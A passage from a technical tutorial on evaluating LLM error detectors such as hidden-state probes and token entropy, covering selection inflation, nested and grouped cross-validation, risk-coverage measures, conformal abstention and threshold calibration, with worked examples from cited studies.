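0.70 + 2.04 × 0.03 × √(1 − *r*)

where 2.04 is the expected maximum of 30 independent draws, in standard deviations.

| Layers tried | Correlation between their errors | Expected AUROC of the best |
|---|---|---|
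| 1 | | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.746 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.761 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.719 |

With 1,000 test questions, the standard error is about 0.019, and the inflation shrinks in proportion. At a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be 0.012, still two-fifths of the probe's lead over entropy.

Guo and colleagues measured this kind of inflation on real data. For each benchmark, they had 15 to 40 methods of questioning Jev and combining its answers. They split each benchmark in half 20 times. Each time, they picked the best method on one half and compared it on the other half with the method that did best there. The median gap over 38 benchmarks was 0.014, and the largest was 0.129, on a benchmark with a few dozen examples. On the 16 benchmarks with at least 150 examples and a reasonable balance of labels, the median was 0.008.

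Both medians are much smaller than 0.061, the inflation for 30 independent layers. Many of the methods reuse the same answers from Jev, so their errors are strongly correlated, and some methods really are better than others, so luck has less effect on which one scores best. Layers may behave differently, so the team can't just subtract 0.014 from its own result. But even a small inflation can matter. Questions written for a specific benchmark beat a generic question by a median of only 0.006 on held-out halves (95% interval −0.004 to 0.015). Picking the best question on the test data would have overstated the result by 0.008, which is more than the gain.

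### Fit, select, test

The usual protection is to divide the graded answers into three sets. Suppose the team has 2,000 graded answers besides the 1,000 in its test set. It could proceed as follows:

1. Set the 1,000 test answers aside before training anything.
2. Use 1,500 of the others as the fitting set. Train one probe for every combination of layer, token position and penalty, with scaling constants computed from these 1,500 answers only.
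3. Score the remaining 500, the selection set, with every probe and keep the best. Choose the settings of the baselines, the prompt and the threshold on the same 500.
4. Freeze everything, score the 1,000 test answers once, and report the result.

The best AUROC on the selection set is inflated for the reasons above, so it isn't a result to report. The chosen probe's test AUROC isn't inflated in this way, because the test answers weren't used to choose the probe. If the selection set is small, the team may still choose a slightly worse layer, and the test AUROC will reflect that layer's performance.

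Some teams retrain the chosen probe on the fitting and selection sets together to give it more examples. Retraining can shift the scores, so a threshold chosen for the old probe may withhold a different share of answers with the new one. The team should either keep the old probe or choose the threshold again without using the test set.

### Nested cross-validation

With only a few hundred graded answers, three separate sets would all be too small. Nested cross-validation lets every answer serve as a test answer, but never for a probe that it helped to build:

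1. Divide the answers into five outer folds and hold one out.
2. Divide the other four-fifths into four inner folds. For each setting, train on three of them, compute the AUROC on the fourth, and repeat until each inner fold has had its turn.
3. Pick the setting with the highest average AUROC over the inner folds.
4. Train a probe with that setting on all of the four-fifths, and compute its AUROC on the outer fold.
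5. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five AUROCs.

With 30 layers and four penalties, this procedure requires training 2,405 probes, which is feasible because linear probes train quickly. The five outer folds may select different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than any single probe. To get a probe for deployment, the team would run the selection once more on all the data.

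The procedure protects only choices made inside the loop. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used a partly nested design in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of a laboratory. They called a family sensitive if that detail lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5, and trained a probe to predict which families were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B.

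On 135 families, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.727 for a classifier trained on token entropy. The researchers chose the probe's penalty and scaling inside each training fold, but they acknowledge that they chose the best of 28 layers using the same families as for the result. The 95% interval for the probe implies a standard error of about 0.04. If all the layers were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best would add about 0.026 to the AUROC, which is most of the probe's lead of 0.033. The true inflation is probably smaller, because the early layers did noticeably worse and had little chance of being chosen.

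For another baseline, which combined nine simple features, Mishra and colleagues used fully nested cross-validation with five outer and four inner folds. They selected a regularisation setting of 0.01 in three outer folds, 10 in another and 100 in the last. With so few families, the best setting depended heavily on which families were in the training data, and they could not have seen this from a single split.

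Pooling scores from different folds can also distort a cross-validated AUROC. For example, suppose 300 of the team's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a useless detector scores every answer by the share of wrong answers in its training data. If the team holds out one answer at a time, each wrong answer scores 299/999 and each right answer scores 300/999. Every wrong answer scores lower than every right one, so the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Computing the AUROC within each of a few large folds and then averaging avoids this problem.

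A three-part split is better when there are thousands of answers, because it tests the exact probe and threshold that the team will deploy. Nested cross-validation is better with a few hundred, but it leaves no untouched answers for a later check, and its outer results are not independent because their training sets overlap. Repeating the split many times doesn't add new data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. That margin reflects how much the result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with another 444 tasks.

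### Keeping related answers together

A random split can put near copies of the same question in both the training and the test set. Suppose the team's 1,000 questions were 250 facts in four wordings each, and the model got 75 of the facts wrong in every wording. If the team put a random fifth of the questions in the test set, 99% of the test questions would have another wording of the same fact in the training set. A detector that copied the label of the most similar training question would then have an AUROC above 0.99, even though it couldn't predict errors on new facts.

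The solution is to split by group, so that all members of a group are on the same side. Four kinds of group are common in tests of language models:

- **Paraphrases and translations.** In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, the same programming problems appear in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers split the problems once for all three languages, so no problem could appear in training in one language and in the test in another.
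- **Questions about one entity.** If the model has confused two football clubs, it will probably get the founding year, the stadium and the manager wrong together.
- **Turns of one conversation.** A false claim in the second turn often returns in the fifth.
- **Samples of one question.** A probe that reads the last token before the answer gets the same activation vector for all ten samples, so a random split would put exact copies on both sides.

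In nested cross-validation, the inner folds need the same grouping as the outer ones. Otherwise, the selection step will favour settings that help the probe memorise. The number of groups also limits how much the test can establish, so the team should resample whole groups when computing intervals.

Finding the groups can be difficult. Mishra and colleagues kept all versions of a family together and found no exact duplicates across their splits. But when they masked the numbers and renamed the variables to compare the problems' structure, 110 of the 155 families appeared to share a template with at least one other family. A held-out family could therefore still resemble one in the training set.

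### When the source gives the label away

Grouping doesn't help if the two classes come from different places. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to separate hazardous medical cases from benign ones, as part of a study that also tried to correct the hazards the model missed. The best of 28 layers reached an AUROC of 0.982. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and the other half were real messages from patient encounters. The two sources had very different shares of hazards:

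| | Physician-written | Real messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 132 | 12 | 144 |
| Benign | 68 | 188 | 256 |

A detector that scores every physician-written case 1 and every real message 0 ignores the medical content. It flags 132/144 = 91.7% of the hazards and 68/256 = 26.6% of the benign cases, so its AUROC is ½ + ½ × (0.917 − 0.266) = 0.83. Physician-written cases and real messages probably differ in length, vocabulary and tidiness, and a probe could easily pick up these differences. The cross-validation balanced the labels across folds but kept both sources in every fold, so it could not show whether the probe was relying on the source.

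The AUROC within each source would show how much this matters. The paper's appendix lists AUROCs for all 28 layers, but only for the two sources together. The counts still give a rough lower bound on the AUROC for physician-written cases. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case, so an AUROC of 0.9816 means that the probe ranked about 678 of them wrongly. Both cases are physician-written in 132 × 68 = 8,976 of these pairs. Even if all 678 mistakes were among them, the AUROC on physician-written cases would be 1 − 678/8,976 = 0.92. The bound is approximate because the AUROC of 0.9816 may be an average over folds.

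The probe must therefore have picked up much more than the source. The evidence is much weaker for the real messages, which are closer to what a deployed system would see. They contribute only 12 × 188 = 2,256 pairs, so the same calculation gives a lower bound of just 0.70 on their AUROC, and that bound is based on only 12 hazards.

Basu and colleagues interpret the result as near-perfect knowledge inside the model, but a probe on layer 0, the earliest they tested, already scored 0.964. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in the case, and that early in the model, the average is probably little more than a summary of the words. A classifier trained on the text alone might do nearly as well, but they didn't test one.

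Mishra and colleagues do report results within groups, and the difference is large. They built 15 more families after training a probe and scored them with its weights frozen, which is a good way to guarantee that test data are new. The AUROC was 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 on one type of problem and 0.688 on the other. The 15 families had 10 × 5 = 50 pairs of one sensitive and one stable family:

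| Pairs | Ranked correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both families of the distractor type | 4 | 6 |
| Both families of the unit-conversion type | 11 | 16 |
| One family of each type | 26 | 28 |
| All | 41 | 50 |

The probe tended to give unit-conversion problems higher scores, and 8 of those 10 families were sensitive, compared with 2 of the 5 families with distractors. It therefore did well on pairs of families from different types, which raised the overall AUROC above the AUROC within either type. The samples are too small to measure the AUROC within either type precisely, but combining types can raise the overall AUROC in this way in a test of any size.

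Question difficulty can have the same effect when the data include several attempts at each question. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, detectors of faulty programs worked across benchmarks largely by recognising problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem, which a system must do to choose among them. Kirin also compared attempts at the same question, using 73 held-out pairs. Log-probabilities and facts about the question ranked 52% of the pairs correctly, adding the hidden states raised this to 69%, and a classifier using only word counts from the reasoning reached 75%.

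### Holding out families, datasets and models

A grouped split tests the probe on new questions of a kind it has already seen. To find out whether the probe works more widely, the team has to hold out a larger unit, such as all questions of one kind.

| Held out | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| A family of questions, such as one template or topic | The detector works on new topics in the same format |
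| A whole dataset | It also works when the task, the wording and the typical answers change |
| A whole model | The method for building the detector works on other models |

When researchers hold out a model, they usually have to train a new probe for it, since the same position in the activation vector means different things in different models. They carry over the procedure instead, such as reading the activations about two-thirds of the way through the layers. If they choose a new best layer using the new model's test answers, those answers are no longer a held-out test of the procedure.

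Mishra and colleagues held out whole types of problem and found no transfer. A probe trained on problems with an irrelevant variable scored 0.451 on problems with a distractor in the same units as the answer, and the reverse gave 0.511.

Their test on held-out areas of physics is harder to interpret. The probe scored 0.750, against an average of 0.734 after shuffling labels 1,000 times, so they conclude that transfer to new areas isn't established. But shuffling the sensitivity labels should give about 0.5, so they may have shuffled something else, perhaps the assignment of families to areas. If so, the result would mean that a new area was no harder for the probe than a random set of held-out families, which is much better than their conclusion suggests.

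### Do probes work on new data?

A lower AUROC on a new dataset doesn't necessarily mean that the probe's weights fail to transfer, because the new errors may be harder for any detector to find. Token entropy is a useful comparison because it has no weights to transfer. Suppose the team's probe falls from 0.78 to 0.70 on a second dataset while entropy falls from 0.75 to 0.72. The probe has lost 0.05 more than entropy and now trails it by 0.02. The team could also train a fresh probe on the second dataset. If the fresh probe reached 0.77, the activations would still contain the information, and the first probe's drop would be due to its old weights.

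On new topics in ParaRel, the probe of Seo and colleagues lost 0.185 and fell behind their first-token confidence score, which gained 0.039. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) also found that probes did not consistently beat entropy, log-probability or self-consistency. The researchers trained the probes on language models using tools in ordinary conditions and then tested them under attack, with three models and 96 groups of tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B under one kind of attack, all these baselines did better than the probe, and six of the comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

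Ostmeier and colleagues tested five models on five datasets, but they give conflicting figures for how well a hidden-state probe transfers to another domain. They report an AUROC of 0.739 after transfer in the main text, but a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 in an appendix. Token entropy averaged 0.646, so the transferred probe is either well ahead of entropy or slightly behind it. Their own score, which needs no training, measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It averaged 0.736, about the same as the higher figure for the transferred probe. They graded most answers by exact match, which could favor some scores over others.

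The best evidence for transfer comes from *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, which tried to predict whether a model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. One probe used only the part of the activations that controls the verdict, which the researchers found by copying pieces of the activations from one example to another and checking whether the verdict changed. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe beat the model's output confidence by 0.11 in the programming language the probe was trained on and by 0.09 in a new one. The advantage did not carry over consistently to a second model, gpt-oss, and no method of predicting verdicts transferred reliably from one benchmark to another.

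These results suggest that a probe can still beat entropy when the change is modest, such as a new programming language for the same kind of problem. With a new topic, task or attack, entropy is often as good or better. An AUROC of 0.78 on questions like those in training is therefore not enough reason to choose the probe for a product whose questions will change.

Entropy does need a threshold to flag answers, and the threshold may fail to transfer to new data even when the ranking does. Guo and colleagues found that Jev ranked examples well, with a median AUROC of about 0.9, but its average predicted probability of failure typically differed from a benchmark's true failure rate by 0.125. At a fixed threshold, it would flag too many answers on some benchmarks and too few on others. Any detector may need a few graded answers from the new data to set its threshold, and those answers can't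 be in the test set.

### What to write down before opening the test set

Writing the choices down in advance makes it harder to adjust them later without noticing. Mishra and colleagues registered their definition of a sensitive family before they trained any probe. When they later tried other cut-offs, the registered one gave an AUROC of 0.731 and the most favorable one gave 0.782, so choosing the cut-off afterwards could have raised the AUROC by 0.05.

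Before the team scores its 1,000 test answers, it should record:

- **The test set:** which questions it contains, how the team grouped them, and how many groups there are.
- **The grader:** its exact prompt and version, and the rules for refusals and partial answers.
- **The answers:** the model version, prompt, temperature and number of samples.
- **The detector:** its weights, layer, token position, penalty, scaling constants and score direction.
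- **The baselines:** their formulas and settings, and how many settings the team tried for each method.
- **The main comparison:** which two scores the team will compare, on which measure, and how large a difference would justify deploying the probe.
- **The threshold:** its value, and the data that the team used to choose it.
- **The subgroups:** the sources, topics and question types for which the team will report separate results.
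- **The random seeds:** *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the seeds of one of its probes are not on record, so it is unknown whether they overlap with those of another.
- **The rule for mistakes:** if someone finds a bug after the test, the team will report the results from before and after the fix, and will use new questions for any further tuning.

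## Measuring abstention as well as AUROC

The probe's AUROC lead of 0.78 to 0.75 could come mostly from thresholds the team would never use. The team therefore also has to compare the two detectors' selective risk at the coverage it needs.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. To draw one, the team sorts its 1,000 test answers from lowest score to highest and computes, for each *k*, the share of the first *k* answers that are wrong. That share is the selective risk at a coverage of *k*/1,000.

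At 80% coverage, the system withholds the 200 answers with the highest scores. If 120 of the 200 answers the probe withholds are wrong, 180 of the remaining 800 are wrong, so selective risk falls from 30% to 22.5%. If token entropy withholds 110 wrong answers, the risk is 190/800 = 23.75%. The rows for lower coverage also use invented numbers, chosen to match the two AUROCs.

| Coverage | Perfect ranking | Probe | Token entropy |
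|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 23.75% |
| 60% | 0% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

At 80% coverage, the probe spares users ten wrong answers per 1,000 questions, which may not be worth the effort of training and maintaining it. At 20% coverage, it nearly halves the risk, but that comparison is based on 10 wrong answers versus 18. The low-coverage end of any risk-coverage curve is noisy because one more wrong answer among the ten most trusted raises the risk by ten percentage points.

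### Detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose the team also computes semantic entropy, and many answers tie at zero.

| Semantic entropy | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Low, but above zero | 400 | 64 | 16% |
| Zero | 400 | 60 | 15% |

If the order within the first two groups is random, semantic entropy ranks 163,800 of the 210,000 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.78, the same as the probe's. At 80% coverage, its risk is much lower, at 124/800 = 15.5% against the probe's 22.5%. But lowering the coverage further barely reduces its risk. At 40% coverage, the system gives only the answers with zero entropy, and 15% of them are wrong, compared with 8% for the probe. No threshold can separate those 400 answers, and giving a random half of them would leave the risk at 15% on average.

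Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor. A better ranking of the other 600 answers would raise the AUROC of semantic entropy without lowering the error rate among the 400. The AUROC is a poor measure of the floor because only 60 × 340 = 20,400 of the pairs, about a tenth, have both answers in the zero group. A team that needs a risk below 10% should therefore check the error rate among the lowest-scoring answers before looking at the AUROC.

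AUROC and performance at one threshold disagreed in the physics experiment of Mishra and colleagues, where the probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of the entropy classifier. They also compared the two at thresholds that flagged 10% of the stable problem families. There, the probe missed 71.4% of the sensitive families and entropy missed 64.3%. With 70 sensitive families, that is 50 missed against 45. Adding the hidden states to their nine simple features gave the highest AUROC of all, 0.772, and it also missed 50. (One passage in the appendix gives the 71.4% only to this combination, but the table and the main text give it to the probe too.)

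A gap of five families could easily be luck, and the threshold depends on the six or seven stable families with the highest scores. The label also marked sensitive problems rather than wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is weak evidence that entropy is the better detector at that threshold.

### Averages over the whole curve

Researchers often want one number for the whole risk-coverage curve. The most common is the area under it, or AURC, which is the average selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. A useless score has an AURC equal to the model's error rate *r*, so 0.30 for the team's model. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the system has to give wrong answers once coverage passes 70%. Its value is

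perfect AURC = *r* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *r*)

which is 0.050 for *r* = 0.3. AURC therefore rewards both a more accurate model and a better ranking, and comparing it between models mixes the two.

Excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking to isolate ranking quality, but the result still depends partly on the model's accuracy. At error rate *r*, a useless score has an excess of −(1 − *r*) log(1 − *r*). This is 0.250 when the model is wrong on 30% of questions and 0.095 when it is wrong on 10%, although the ranking is equally bad in both cases. When two detectors score the same answers, AURC and E-AURC put them in the same order because the same constant is subtracted from both.

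Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. An error raises the selective risk at every coverage that includes it, and raises it most when the system gives few answers. In a ranking of 1,000 answers from most to least trusted, an error in 10th place adds about 44 times as much to the AURC as one in 900th place.

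Their alternative starts from generalised risk, which divides the wrong answers given by all the questions rather than by the answers given:

- selective risk at 80% coverage = 180/800 = 22.5%
- generalised risk at 80% coverage = 180/1,000 = 18%

The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is the AUGRC. In this area, the error in 10th place counts only about ten times as much as the one in 900th. The AUGRC also has a simple formula, where *a* is the model's accuracy:

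AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The probe's AUGRC is 0.22 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.091. If the team chose the coverage at random, the system would answer 9.1% of all questions wrongly on average. The second term would remain even with a perfect ranking. A more accurate model can largely make up for a poor detector. A model with a 20% error rate and a score no better than chance has an AUGRC of 0.100, almost as good as the team's system.

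Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them. But once the answers and their grades are fixed, AUGRC depends only on AUROC, so it ranks the team's detectors exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC has an advantage over AUROC when the models differ in accuracy or when errors differ in severity. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also defines selective risk for any loss, so a dangerous error could count more than a harmless one.

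Partial AUROC restricts the comparison to a useful range of thresholds. The full AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of wrong answers withheld against the share of right answers withheld. If the team must not withhold more than 10% of right answers, it can compute the area between 0% and 10% and divide by the largest possible area in that range. If it must withhold at least 80% of wrong answers, it can instead use the area under the curve that lies above the 80% level. Like the full AUROC, neither version depends on how often the model is wrong.

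| Measure | Probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.137 | 0.156 | 0.168 | 0.050 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Partial AUROC, at most 10% of right answers withheld | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.496 | 1 |
| Partial AUROC, at least 80% of wrong answers withheld | 0.441 | 0.374 | 0.243 | 1 |

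These values assume that answers are in random order within each group of 200 for the probe and token entropy, and within each group in the table for semantic entropy.

AURC ranks semantic entropy last because it gives heavy weight to that method's 60 confident errors. This weighting suits a system that must be very reliable, but the formula sets the weights without regard to the team's product. Partial AUROC is closer to the decision the team has to make, but the choice of range alone can reverse the ranking, so the team should fix the range before it sees the results. If the team already knows its coverage or target risk, it should compare the detectors at that point and use the area metrics as supporting evidence.

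### Choosing a threshold for a target risk

Suppose the team promises that at most 10% of the answers its system gives will be wrong. According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the central calibration problem is to meet such a limit while answering as many questions as possible. The usual method picks the largest threshold at which the observed risk on a set of graded answers, the calibration set, is no more than 10%. The team can use the 500 answers in its selection set as the calibration set.

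The true risk will often be higher than the target. Suppose a threshold has a true risk of 12% and accepts 200 calibration answers. The chance of seeing 20 or fewer errors among them is about 23%, so the threshold will sometimes pass by luck. The method also tries many thresholds and keeps the largest that passes, which makes it more likely to select one that passed by luck.

A useless detector can appear to meet the 10% target even though its true risk is 30% at every threshold. The calibration answer with the lowest score has a 70% chance of being right, and when it is, a threshold that accepts only that answer has an observed risk of zero. So at least 70% of the time, the method returns a threshold that appears to meet the target, but 30% of the answers it lets through are wrong.

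Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, analyse the problem with a running total. For a 10% target, each accepted right answer subtracts 0.1 from the total and each accepted wrong answer adds 0.9. The observed risk is at or below 10% exactly when the total is at or below zero. As the threshold rises, the total moves up and down, so it can drop back to zero by chance after the risk has become too high. An earlier method, LEC, requires a total of −1 or less, which amounts to counting one extra error. Wang and colleagues construct an exact counterexample in which LEC still exceeds its target.

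Their correction starts from a cautious threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then uses the calibration set to extend it by a limited number of answers. The limit depends on the safety margin, which is the coverage at the cautious threshold multiplied by the gap between its true risk and the target. Suppose the target risk is 10% and the team starts at 20% coverage, where the probe's true risk is 5%. The margin is 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.01. With 500 calibration answers, the less conservative of their two formulas lets the threshold move past only one more answer. The probe would meet the target at 40% coverage, so the system gives only about half the answers it could. In their experiments on three question-answering datasets, the method let the system answer usefully more questions than the cautious threshold alone, but it was conservative when the margin was small.

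The guarantee also holds only on average, over possible calibration sets as well as future questions, so the threshold a team gets from its one calibration set can be too loose.

Target calibration error (TCE) is the average absolute difference between the target risk and the risk on the test set, over a range of targets. If the team sets targets of 10%, 15% and 20% and gets test-set risks of 12%, 16% and 19%, the TCE is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.3 percentage points. Phillips and colleagues, who introduce the measure, use targets from 5% to 30%.

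For a 10% risk target, TCE penalizes an actual risk of 8% as much as one of 12%, although only the second exceeds the target. It also ignores coverage, so a system that answers 1% of questions can have an excellent TCE. Selective risk is undefined for a system that answers nothing, so Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate. For the team's model, always abstaining would give a TCE of about 12.5 points. The team should therefore report the coverage and the signed error at each target alongside the average.

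### An exact bound on the risk

The team can also ask how high the true risk could plausibly be, given what it observed. Suppose it fixes a threshold in advance and finds no errors among *n* accepted calibration answers. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of that result would be 0.95^*n*. To claim a risk below 5% with 95% confidence, the team needs this chance to be 5% or less:

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

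The team therefore needs 59 accepted answers if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, 124 if two are and 153 if three are. At 20% coverage, it would have to grade about 295 answers to get 59 accepted ones. These counts assume that the answers are independent, so rewordings of one question don't count separately.

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this calculation to any number of errors. It is the highest risk at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as the team observed. At 20% coverage, the system might accept 100 of the team's 500 calibration answers, 5 of them wrong. The observed risk is 5%, but the bound is 10.2%, so the team can't quite claim to meet its 10% target. With four times as many calibration answers, the threshold for 40% coverage might accept 800 of the 2,000, with 64 wrong. The bound would then be about 9.8%, so the system could answer twice as many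 questions and meet the target.

Each bound is valid for one threshold. If the team computes it for many thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold may look best only by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) addresses this by fixing a list of *K* thresholds before looking at the calibration results and dividing the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and the number of error-free answers needed rises from 59 to 104. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

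By contrast, *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) tries every distinct calibration score with an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound and picks the one with the most coverage. The paper explicitly claims no simultaneous guarantee and instead checks the risk on separate test data. This is reasonable, but the bound is not a proof. The paper also records zero risk when the system abstains on everything, so its risk figures mean little without the coverage.

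### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use ranks instead of a formula for the error count. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, first use them to control coverage. The team would proceed as follows for a coverage of 80%:

1. Compute the detector's score for each of the 500 calibration answers. Grades aren't necessary yet.
2. Multiply 0.8 by 501 and round up, which gives 401.
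3. Use the 401st smallest score as the threshold.

If a new question comes from the same source as the 500 calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places when ranked with theirs, so it has a 401/501 (80.04%) chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds for any detector, even one whose scores don't predict failures.

Coverage alone doesn't limit the errors, so Xu and colleagues add a second guarantee, based on Bayes' rule:

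P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered)

Suppose 350 of the 500 calibration answers are right and 310 of those pass the threshold. Their formula gives a lower bound of (310/351) / (0.8 + 1/501) × 350/500 = 77.1% on the accuracy of the answers given, so the risk should be at most 22.9%.

This figure needs caution because its derivation treats the calibration accuracy, 350/500, as the model's true accuracy, although it is an estimate with a standard error of about two points. For a threshold fixed in advance that accepted the same answers, 91 of them wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound on the risk would be about 26%. The conformal figure is therefore closer to a good estimate than a worst case. In a test of Gemma-3-4B on simple factual questions, the observed accuracy did exceed the bound across a wide range of thresholds.

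A guarantee also can't make a weak detector useful. Across six datasets, Xu and colleagues' best method averaged only 75.0% accuracy on the questions it answered.

Xu and colleagues describe an earlier conformal method that limits a different quantity, the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong. Traub and colleagues call this the generalised risk. A system that answers 5% of questions and gets all of them wrong has a joint error of 5%, so when a paper reports "error below 5%", it helps to check whether the denominator is all questions or only the answered ones.

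All these guarantees assume that the calibration and deployment data are alike. The conformal guarantees formally require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions together with the new one wouldn't change the probability of any result. This condition can fail if users bring new topics or rephrase questions that the system declines, or if the team changes the prompt or the model.

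The damage can be large even when the detector still ranks answers equally well. At the threshold for 80% coverage, the team's probe withholds 40% of wrong answers and 11.4% of right ones. Suppose it keeps those rates on a harder set of questions, where the model is wrong 45% of the time. On 1,000 such questions, the system gives 270 wrong answers and about 487 right ones, so selective risk rises from 22.5% to 36% even though the AUROC is still 0.78.

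A single test split can't show whether a procedure's guarantee holds 95% of the time. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), which replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of withholding them, uses a better test design. It sets its thresholds with a conformal-style method, repeats the evaluation 500 times per dataset, and separately tests the thresholds on data from a different distribution.

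### What a wrong answer costs

A target of 10% is arbitrary unless it reflects the cost of errors. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes the cost explicit. For a chosen number *t* between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

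*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

The system should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. If the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a right answer, then *t* = 0.75 and the system should withhold any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If the penalty is nine times the reward, *t* = 0.9. This limit applies to each answer, so the selective risk, which averages over all the answers given, will usually be lower than 1 − *t*.

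The average score per question, or utility, follows from the risk-coverage curve:

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*)

Applied to the invented detectors, with coverage in steps of 20%, the rule gives these best choices:

| An error costs | Probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as a right answer gains (*t* = 0.5) | 80% coverage, 0.220 | 80%, 0.210 | 80%, 0.276 |
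| Three times as much (*t* = 0.75) | 40%, 0.068 | 40%, 0.062 | 80%, 0.076 |
| Nine times as much (*t* = 0.9) | 20%, 0.010 | 20% or 40%, 0.002 | Abstain always, 0 |

Semantic entropy is the best choice when errors are minor, but it is unsuitable when they are serious, because even the answers it rates as most certain are wrong 15% of the time. The probe has the same AUROC, but it is the better choice when errors are serious and the worse one when they are minor.

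Abstaining usually has a downside in practice. If a person reviews each withheld answer, the team can subtract a penalty for each review. With a gain of 1 for a right answer, a loss of 9 for a wrong one and a penalty of 2 for a review, the system should answer when 10*p* − 9 is greater than −2, or when *p* is above 0.7 instead of 0.9.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, which a good ranking doesn't provide. Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaging the utility over *t* = 0.65 and *t* = 0.85. When they used the model's own P(True) directly as the probability, the system answered 71.0% of questions with a risk of 35.7%, and utility was −0.075. They then made the probabilities more accurate by fitting a logistic curve to the scores on 500 graded answers. AUROC stayed at 0.779, but coverage fell to 20.2%, risk fell to 23.0%, and utility rose to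 0.024. The whole improvement came from a better-placed threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

They also trained a separate copy of the model on 8,000 graded examples to judge the answers. This raised the AUROC to 0.852, coverage to 30.9% and utility to 0.042, and lowered the risk to 14.5%. The gain in utility over the calibrated P(True) has a 99% interval of 0.010 to 0.026, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

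On 500 questions from NQ-Open, the trained judge again had a much better AUROC than P(True), 0.787 against 0.648. Its utility was −0.012, better than the −0.031 of the calibrated P(True) but worse than the zero a system would score by never answering. The researchers had fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA and reused them unchanged, so the threshold was probably wrong for the new questions.

Grading errors also account for some of the shortfall. Terven and colleagues used exact match, and a partial review found 19 NQ-Open responses that this method had wrongly marked as errors. After those corrections, the judge's utility was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so it might be slightly better or slightly worse than always abstaining. A team that measures utility should include "never answer" among its baselines, because a detector can beat token entropy and still do worse than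 never answering.

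## Testing whether a difference in AUROC is real

The team's AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.75 come from one sample of 1,000 questions, and another sample would give slightly different values. Even if the probe and token entropy were equally good, one would score higher on almost any sample. To judge whether a gap of 0.03 is larger than chance would usually produce, the team needs the gap's standard error, which depends on how many wrong answers the sample contains and how similarly the two detectors rank the answers.

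### The standard error of one AUROC

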